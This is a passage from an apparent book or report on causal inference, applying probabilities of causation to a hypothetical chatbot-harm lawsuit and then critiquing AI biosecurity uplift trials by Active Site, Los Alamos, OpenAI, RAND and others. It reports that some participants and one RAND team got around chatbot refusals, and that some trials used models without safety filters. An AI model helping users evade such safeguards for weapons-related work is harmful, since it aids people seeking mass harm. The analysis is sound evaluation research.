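Group data usually cannot determine any of these exactly, because nobody can be observed over the same year both with and without the chatbot. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the narrowest ranges the data allow. The ranges below are for a rare harm with no confounding, where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of harm with and without exposure and p₁ is greater than p₀.

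| | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | p₁ / (1 − p₀) | about 1 to 3 in 10,000 |
| Probability of both | p₁ − p₀ | p₁ | 1 to 3 in 10,000 |

The lowest possible value for the probability of necessity is the excess fraction. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio.

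The three probabilities take their lowest possible values if the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, an assumption called *monotonicity*. The probability that the chatbot was necessary for Ruth's crisis would then be exactly one third, and the probability of sufficiency would be about 1 in 10,000. A cause can therefore be fairly likely to have been necessary in a given case but almost never sufficient.

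To see why monotonicity matters, we can sort people into four groups by whether they would have a crisis with and without the chatbot. Some would have a crisis only if they used it, some would have one either way, some would have one only if they did not use it, and the rest would stay well either way. The chatbot protects people in the third group, perhaps by persuading them to call a doctor. Each row below gives possible numbers per 100,000 people.

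| Crisis only with the chatbot | Crisis either way | Crisis only without it | Probability of necessity for a user in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 33% |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

In every row, 30 people have a crisis if everyone uses the chatbot (the first two columns) and 20 if nobody does (the second and third). A perfect trial with unlimited participants would therefore give the same result in all four rows. The 1,000 extra crises among ten million users are a net figure, which could consist of 1,000 people harmed and none protected, or 3,000 harmed and 2,000 protected. A health ministry that wants fewer crises may care mainly about the net figure, but Ruth's claim depends on which row is correct.

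Monotonicity is plausible for some poisons, but much less so for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about their problems, because just a few conversations that prevented harm would violate it. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) presents methods for estimating these probabilities that require either monotonicity or conditional independence, and it acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice.

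Better data about people can narrow the range without such assumptions. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from measured characteristics of the people studied. Suppose half of the population lives alone. Their crisis rate is 50 per 100,000 with the chatbot and 20 without it, while everyone else's is 10 with it and 20 without. The overall rates are still 30 and 20. But if Ruth lives alone, the chance that the chatbot was necessary for her crisis is at least (50 − 20)/50, or 60%, which the overall risk ratio of 1.5 doesn't show.

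### Why the risk need not double

When the risk ratio is above 2, the excess fraction is above one half. Courts have often used this threshold to test whether an exposure "more likely than not" caused a person's illness. Ruth's claim fails that test because her risk ratio is 1.5.

If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 means that the probability of necessity is above one half for the exposed cases as a group. The probability can also exceed one half when the ratio is below 2, because the excess fraction is only its lowest possible value. Sanders and colleagues make this point against courts that exclude evidence whenever the ratio falls short of 2. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes equating the excess fraction with the probability of necessity without qualification as one of the most common errors experts make, and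 reports that the error has entered precedents and legislation.

In Ruth's case, the probability of necessity exceeds one half if the chatbot protects more than 5 people per 100,000. With the overall rates fixed, evidence that the chatbot prevents some crises therefore makes it more likely that it caused hers. If the developer shows that the chatbot saved many users, it must also have harmed more users than the excess fraction suggests, because otherwise the rate among users would be below 30.

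The excess fraction can also be too low when an exposure hastens harm that would have happened anyway. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, courts also count an exposure as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later but still before the study ends. The other two survive. There is one death in each group, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, although the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed. Similarly, some of the 20 people in 100,000 who would have had a crisis anyway might have had it in November without the chatbot instead of in March. The chatbot would then have contributed to more than 10 of the 30 crises among users, even if it never prevented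 one.

Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, using numbers they acknowledge are contrived. A patient dies after taking a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who do not. The risk ratio is 1.14 and the excess fraction is 12.5%. In an observational study of patients who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. Neither study seems to support the family's claim.

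Together, however, the two studies prove its case. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 patients in the second study had taken the drug, 28 of them would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths. So, leaving aside sampling error, the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. This argument does not assume monotonicity and works despite severe confounding in the second study, but it requires both studies to describe the same population.

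When monotonicity holds, the same reasoning gives a general formula, which divides the number of cases that removing the exposure would prevent by the number of cases among the exposed. If 100,000 people use the chatbot and 100,000 do not, there are 50 cases, 30 among users and 20 among non-users. Without the chatbot there would be 40, so the formula gives 10/30, as before. If insomnia explained the whole difference between the groups, there would still be 50 cases without the chatbot, and the formula would give zero.

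The probability of causation could be anywhere from one third to 1, so Ruth has not yet shown that causation is more likely than not, which she must do to win. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that when the risk ratio is below 2, epidemiological evidence cannot by itself settle whether the probability is above or below one half. Ruth would need other evidence, such as her chat history or data on people like her.

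A ratio above 2 does not guarantee success either. Sanders and colleagues point out that the ratio is only as reliable as the studies that produced it, and that the claimant may differ from the people studied. If the users in the study talked to the chatbot for three hours a day and Ruth used it twice, their risk ratio is a poor guide to hers.

### Causes that lower the probability

The account faces a different difficulty when a cause replaces something more dangerous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy want to break a bottle with rocks. Billy has a 90% chance of hitting it and Suzy has a 50% chance, but he lets her go first and plans to throw only if she doesn't. There is a 10% chance that he won't stick to his plan. The bottle therefore has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of breaking if Suzy doesn't throw, and a 54.5% chance if she does. She throws, Billy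 doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle. Her throw caused the bottle to break even though it made that outcome less likely.

AI systems will often be in Suzy's position. Suppose a health insurer's telephone helpline gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, and the insurer replaces it with a chatbot that does so 2% of the time. The chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest at home, and he dies of a heart attack that a hospital could have treated. The chatbot's advice caused his death, even though replacing the helpline made dangerous advice less likely.

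The philosopher David Lewis dealt with cases like Suzy's by breaking the story into steps. Once her rock is in the air and Billy has stayed put, the bottle's chance of breaking depends on that rock. Similarly, once the man has contacted the chatbot, the answer "rest at home" makes his death much more likely than "call an ambulance" would have. Introducing the chatbot lowered the risk, but this answer raised it, so an investigator has to say which event they are assessing. The choice could matter in court because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, Anglo-American courts do not hold someone liable for a harm that their act did not make more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it.

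The opposite problem arises when a factor raises the probability of a harm but does not produce it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, Billy's throw raises the bottle's chance of breaking from 50% to 95%. But if his rock misses and hers hits, he did not break it. Likewise, a chatbot might encourage a man to stop taking his medication, but before he acts on the advice, he has a crisis because the pharmacy gave him the wrong pills. Lewis acknowledged that his theory had trouble with such cases. Probability-raising is much better suited to general causation than to specific causation.

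### How much an unmeasured factor can explain

In practice, the greater danger is that the account will count factors as causes when they are not. Cartwright's rule requires researchers to hold every other cause fixed, but they can adjust only for causes they have thought of and measured. If they treat any remaining association as causal, they will attribute to the chatbot harm that came from the causes they missed, however large the study.

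A larger ratio is harder to explain by an unmeasured difference between users and non-users. For a single unmeasured factor to produce a ratio of 1.5 when chatbot use has no real effect, it must be at least 1.5 times as common among users as among non-users, and it must raise the risk of a crisis at least 1.5 times. Insomnia easily met both conditions in the example where it explained the whole difference, since it was twice as common among users and raised the risk sixfold. Many ordinary differences between heavy chatbot users and other people could meet them too, including loneliness, unemployment and earlier illness. For the tenfold ratio that Doll and Hill found for smoking and lung cancer, both figures would have to be at least ten, and it is hard to think of such a factor that nobody has noticed. Hill included the strength of an association among the points to consider before calling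 it causal.

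## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices

Researchers have used randomised trials, which avoid confounding by unmeasured factors, to study whether chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure how well novices do harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. The outcome is success at a task, not an injury. Even if chatbots clearly improved novices' performance, harm would also require someone who intends it and can get the materials.

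### What the Active Site trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind up to that time. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their results did not know which group each person was in.

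The trial had five tasks. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core series that models how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
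|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

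A risk ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often. The p-values are one-sided, so they test only for an advantage from AI. None of the differences is significant at the 5% level, although the AI group did better on every task except molecular cloning.

Cell culture came closest. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 in the AI group succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 in the internet group (62.5%), a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result deserves less weight than the comparison of all participants, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, before anyone leaves. The same number stayed in each group, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so finding a p-value of 0.025 is not very surprising.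 However, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In groups of that size, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the AI group would finish, a gap of 17. With success rates like these, chance typically moves the gap by five or six people in either direction, and a gap of more than about nine counts as significant. If the true gap were 17, the result would be significant even in a fairly unlucky trial.

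Only five people in the internet group completed the sequence. The planners had assumed a 53% success rate for cell culture without AI, close to the 55% they observed. But they had assumed 58.5% for molecular cloning and observed 18%, and they had assumed 42% for virus production and observed 12%.

Suppose AI access doubles the odds (successes divided by failures) of completing the sequence. The odds would rise from 5/71 to 10/71, and the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. In a group of 77, we would expect nine or ten successes instead of five, a gap of between four and five people. By the usual approximation, the gap must be about six to be statistically significant, so the trial would not detect the doubling unless chance widened the gap.

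Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have the intended 90% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had.

Small counts also make the estimate unstable. Active Site points out in its summary that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The AI group's slightly worse result is therefore almost no evidence that chatbots hinder novices.

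### All-or-nothing and step-by-step measures

Completing the whole sequence of three tasks is the outcome that matters most for safety, because someone who fails at any of them does not end up with a virus. But this measure does not distinguish a participant who mastered two tasks from one who gave up in the first week.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI help raises the chance of success from 40% to 50% on each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. With about 76 people per group, researchers have roughly a 35% chance of detecting the difference, whether they compare success on one task or on the full sequence. If they count how many tasks each person completed, that chance rises to about 70%, because every task contributes evidence. This improvement in detection would be smaller with real participants, since people who are good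 at one task tend to be good at the others.

If AI helps with only one of the three tasks, the chance of completing them all rises from 6.4% to 8%, and the same trial would detect that increase about one time in ten. This is closer to what may have happened at Active Site. Only 12 people in the AI group succeeded at molecular cloning, so no more than 12 could have completed the sequence, however much the chatbots helped with cell culture.

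Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks, all but micropipetting, into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last step of molecular cloning. A statistical model of this progress estimated the probability that AI access helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The steps are not independent, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be. Nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third, so a group that takes an early lead will often still be ahead several steps later. The same people also attempted all four tasks. The result is better treated as a few related comparisons that mostly favor the same group.

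Some of the early steps are also weak evidence of skill, such as starting the task or requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones. In molecular cloning, the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. The chatbots often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The researchers had also preregistered a halfway milestone for each task. The AI group did better on three of these, by 5 to 11 percentage points, but none of the differences was significant. For virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone.

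The step data therefore make it plausible that AI helped people start and make progress. Whether that matters for safety depends on whether people who get further would eventually finish. Hong and colleagues suggest they might, but the trial stopped after eight weeks, so it could not test this.

### Pooling the tasks after the trial

Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers fitted one model to the results of all five tasks. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. It also assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the results for each task influence the estimates for the others.

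The model produced two estimates that are easy to confuse. For completing the core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For a "typical" task of this kind, including ones that were not in the trial, it estimated a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. (The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the one for the core sequence in the table, but the two come from different calculations.)

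These percentages are probabilities that AI access helps at all, given the data and the model's assumptions. They do not mean that AI helped 85.5% of participants, or that it had an 85.5% chance of being responsible for any one person's success. The figure of 1.42 refers to succeeding at a task, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, presents it as describing progress through the steps.

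The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because it also draws on the other results, mainly cell culture and virus production, where the AI group did better. This is a sensible way to use limited data if the tasks are similar enough that results on one help predict results on another. But if chatbots are good at explaining cell culture and bad at designing DNA assemblies, results on the first are weaker evidence about the second.

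The pooled result is also weaker evidence because the researchers decided to pool after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that gives a more interesting answer. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by trying four models, choosing between them by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and reporting that all four gave similar pooled estimates. However, all four use data from the same 153 people, so their agreement is not a replication. Both intervals also include 1.

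### What the trial shows under each account

AI access was neither necessary nor sufficient for completing the core sequence, because five people completed it without a chatbot and 73 of the 77 people with access failed. (Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.) On the strict account, AI was therefore not a cause of success. This verdict comes from the standard rather than the data, because it would have been the same if 70 of the 77 had succeeded with AI and only five of the 76 without it.

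Under the probability-raising account, the answer is a modest and uncertain yes. The best estimates for most tasks are above 1, but the data are compatible with no effect and, for the full sequence, with a substantial effect in either direction. This uncertainty comes from the data, so a larger trial would reduce it.

On Mackie's account, AI help could be an INUS condition of success, as part of a set that also includes things like persistence, steady hands and a good instructional video. The step data are consistent with this. Many participants may have had help that got them through the early steps but lacked something else they needed to finish. If the chatbots' errors with DNA sequences were among the obstacles, a model that made fewer of them could raise completion rates abruptly, because it would supply the missing part to people who already had the rest. But the trial has not ruled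 out that AI made no difference to anyone's success, in which case it was not a needed part of any set.

As in Ruth's case, the group rates give only a range of probabilities for any one person. If the observed rates for cell culture are taken at face value, about 43 of the 77 people in the AI group would have succeeded without a chatbot, compared with the 53 who did succeed. The chatbot was then necessary for the success of at least 10 of the 53. It could have been necessary for as many as 34 if all 24 people in the group who failed would have succeeded without it. The probability that any one of the 53 needed the chatbot is therefore between about 20% and 65%.

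The conclusion also depends on the standard of proof. The model's figure of 77.8% could support the claim that AI access more likely than not raises the completion rate, but the trial does not show this at the 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which even the cell culture result among regular attenders would not meet. It also advises researchers to report effect sizes and their uncertainty instead of only a verdict.

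### The evidence against uplift

Despite its low power, the trial provides strong evidence against a gain as large as the 21.6 percentage points the researchers had planned for. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core sequence runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was available: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

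The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which also lies outside the interval. But they imply a risk ratio of about 2.3, which lies within the interval for the ratio, as its upper limit is 2.62. So the trial is strong evidence against a large increase in the number of novices who succeed, but it does not rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success. The difference is a better guide than the ratio to how many more people could do this work. Among 1,000 similar novices, the median forecasts would mean 150 more successes with AI, while the upper limit of the trial's interval for the difference would mean about 69.

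Within the AI group, neither the amount of text exchanged with the chatbots (P = 0.34) nor the number of images uploaded (P = 0.82) clearly predicted success at cell culture. A clear dose-response relationship, with more success at higher levels of use, would have supported a causal effect. Its absence is only weak evidence against one, because participants chose how much to use the chatbots, and a benefit would be hidden if those who were struggling asked for more help. The estimate for text is also imprecise, and is compatible with heavy users having anything from modestly lower odds of success to more than twice the odds.

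Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group lost confidence that the chatbots were helping them, while those in the internet group grew more confident that chatbots would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People cannot reliably judge what they would have achieved without a tool, but these answers suggest that the effect may have been small partly because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

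### The Los Alamos trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five had only the internet.

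Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who used the internet without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group had made the intended product.

The ChatGPT group's success rate was three times the internet group's, but if ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to ChatGPT would occur about 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. Even if the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a trial of this size would produce a significant difference only about one time in seven.

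Experts in the trial also offered help to participants in both groups who got stuck, so the success rates partly reflect human assistance, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. This assistance may have helped the internet group catch up on the second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues also conclude that their procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the internet group eventually completed it. In Active Site's trial, the core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished. An all-or-nothing measure works best for a task that most people fail without AI but that many could complete with the right help, and finding such a task takes extensive piloting.

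Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of uplift should not aim for statistical power, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI system and where they go wrong. While developing the study, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

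Unlike a success rate, observations like this can show what conditions AI help depends on. One well-documented case may also be enough to show that a chatbot can get a novice past a particular obstacle. But observations are a poor substitute for comparing groups to estimate how often AI makes the difference between success and failure, because an observer who sees someone follow a chatbot's advice and succeed does not see how that person would have done with a search engine.

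### How far the results apply to newer models

Both trials measured the combined effect of an AI system and the people using it. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR that researchers do not yet know whether such trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the chatbots well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so could have helped them find mistakes. A determined person with more time might get more out of the same system. On the other hand, Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and its chatbots may have been more helpful than the public versions because they lacked the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

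The models are also old by now. Righetti notes that AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. When Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in September 2026 in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they still relied on this randomised laboratory trial, with its models from mid-2025. They also cite a later analysis, according to which trials like this understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think. They report much larger uplift on computer-based biology tasks, but warn against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results.

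After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. If they are right and the internet group's rate is 6.6% again, a trial of the same size would have almost no chance of detecting the difference. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without it. A trial of the same size would almost certainly detect a true difference that large.

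Righetti proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year. That trial cost $1.9 million, but he says most of the costs are fixed and skilled staff are harder to find than money. If the tasks and scoring stayed the same, researchers could combine the internet groups from successive trials to get a much more precise estimate of the success rate without AI. The AI groups would be harder to combine because each would have used different models. Comparing new AI groups with old internet groups would also lose some of the benefit of random assignment, since the people who volunteer may change between trials.

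## Planning and knowledge trials, and the choice of statistical test

In planning and knowledge trials, participants answer questions or write plans, and experts grade the results. These trials are cheaper than laboratory trials and can cover subjects too dangerous for volunteers to attempt in a laboratory. A high grade is further from actual harm than a successful experiment, because someone would still have to carry out the plan.

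### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that was, as far as the company knew, the largest of its kind at the time. It tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

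Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The students' gains were 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other three measures.

These figures do not show that experts benefit more from AI than students do. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and some spent time trying to get around its refusals.

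None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. "At most" is too strong, because a nonsignificant result in groups of 25 does not show that the effect is small. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

### Fifty tests or one

OpenAI judged significance with a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose a company tests whether a chatbot helps people with five unrelated subjects, and it helps with none. At a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Dividing the threshold by five lowers it to 1% and brings that chance back to about 5%. A p-value of 0.03 would then not be significant, although it would be if the company had run only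 one test.

OpenAI ran a separate test for every measure, task and group. It does not report the number of tests or the corrected threshold. However, five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, which implies a threshold of 0.05/50, or 0.1%.

Researchers are much more likely to miss a real effect at the 0.1% level than at the 5% level. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores on one task by 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect the improvement about 80% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 25% of the time at the 0.1% level.

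In a footnote, OpenAI reports that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the correction was a mistake. He says it is meant to stop researchers from testing many unrelated ideas and reporting whichever one happens to look significant. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. Marcus argues that it should have combined all the accuracy scores and run a single uncorrected test, which would have been significant according to the company's own footnote.

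A pooled test can find a significant difference when none of the separate tests does, because small differences in the same direction add up. Suppose the group with AI does better on each of five tasks, with a p-value of about 0.12 each time. None of these differences is significant, even at the 5% level. If the tasks were independent, the p-value for the combined score would be about 0.004. In practice, results from the same people are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the combined p-value would be about 0.035, still significant at the 5% level.

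There is also a case for correcting, because anyone who claims that GPT-4 helps with one particular stage has ten chances to find such an effect in the accuracy scores alone. It is also easier to choose total accuracy as the single test after seeing the results. The researchers could instead have pooled the completeness scores or the times, and could have tested the experts, the students or everyone together. Their report does not name a main outcome chosen in advance. One pooled test for each measure in each group would have meant ten tests and a threshold of 0.5%. We can't tell whether total accuracy would have passed, because, as Marcus complains, OpenAI did not report the p-value.

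Marcus has the better argument on the main question. Whether GPT-4 improves accuracy at all is a single question, and splitting it into many small tests ignores the fact that nearly all the differences favoured the group with the model. His other statistical arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this with five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also points out that on one task, four of 25 experts reached this score with the model, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time. He also chose that task after seeing the results, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to account for such choices.

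Marcus recommends a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test. This would settle the argument about corrections, because nobody could choose the test after seeing the data. But a larger trial would also teach more people about biological threats, which is why OpenAI limited the number of participants in its trial.

Marcus and OpenAI apply the same probability-raising standard of causation. Both ask whether access to GPT-4 raised average scores in a randomised comparison, but they disagree about how strong the evidence must be to conclude that it did. OpenAI wrote that when a study is meant to give early warning of a danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a reason to set a looser threshold than usual, but the correction made it 50 times stricter.

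### RAND's teams and the chatbots' refusals

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a similar study in the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and spent up to seven weeks writing a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots that RAND did not name. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9.

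Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (3.30 against 3.52, p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded from this, and from the low scores of all the plans, that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack.

The comparison between teams is weak support for that conclusion. The published scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of a chatbot from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The average score was about 3.4, and a difference had to exceed roughly one point to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues found that differences between the people on the teams mattered more than access to a chatbot. The comparison group had only four teams, one of which spent the first page of its plan disputing its assigned scenario. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad team could hide a real effect.

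Refusals also affected the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary web searches. The other refused less often, but its users sometimes had to ask four or five times and then check the answer. The experts in the OpenAI study used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so the two studies tested different exposures. RAND's design is appropriate for testing whether a product on sale helps attackers, because refusals are part of the product. But it underestimates what the underlying model could do for someone who removed its safeguards, and a larger trial with the same chatbots would not correct that.

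RAND later added a team that was skilled at getting around safeguards. Its plan received the highest score in the exercise, 5.24, although fewer experts scored it, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the chat logs and interviewing the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed the strength of the plan's biological part mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. On the but-for test, the chatbot was probably not a cause of the high score, because the team would have read the same papers without it.

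Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns against treating either study as conclusive. He notes that the same differences in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This is more relevant to the OpenAI study, where the differences favoured the model, than to RAND's, where the average difference was in the opposite direction.

### Larger effects with newer models

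Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of written and computer-based problems. With AI, participants could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, they had only the internet. They had 90 minutes to 13 hours for each task.

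Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The result does not depend on the choice of significance threshold, because the interval is so far above 1 that the effect would remain significant after a correction for 50 tests.

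Another reason for caution is that the same ten people gave all the answers for six of the eight sets of problems. Most of them had backgrounds outside the sciences, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Alternating helps to cancel out differences in ability, and the many answers from each person show precisely how those ten performed, but the answers show less about how other novices would perform. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI.

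Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. On most sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices with AI, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of the models.

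The exception to the overall pattern was a long virology problem on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that was not significant. All the participants had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reduced the benefit of AI because nobody had to search for it. On Mackie's account, help with finding information can be a needed part of one set of conditions for success but redundant in another, where someone has already supplied the information. The results for this problem are also less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out a required instruction.

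Safeguards seem to have been less of an obstacle than in RAND's exercise. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants who used AI showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards in their written responses. Some of them may have met refusals without mentioning any difficulty, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed for 89.6% of people.

Models from the same period had no clear effect on the completion of laboratory work in the Active Site trial. The two findings are compatible because AI may be much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skills, and solving a problem on paper requires only knowledge.

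### Better plans that would still fail

AI developers run their own uplift trials, though not all of them publish any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, lists one such trial for Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people, and none for the other six. (The list evidently leaves out OpenAI's study of GPT-4.)

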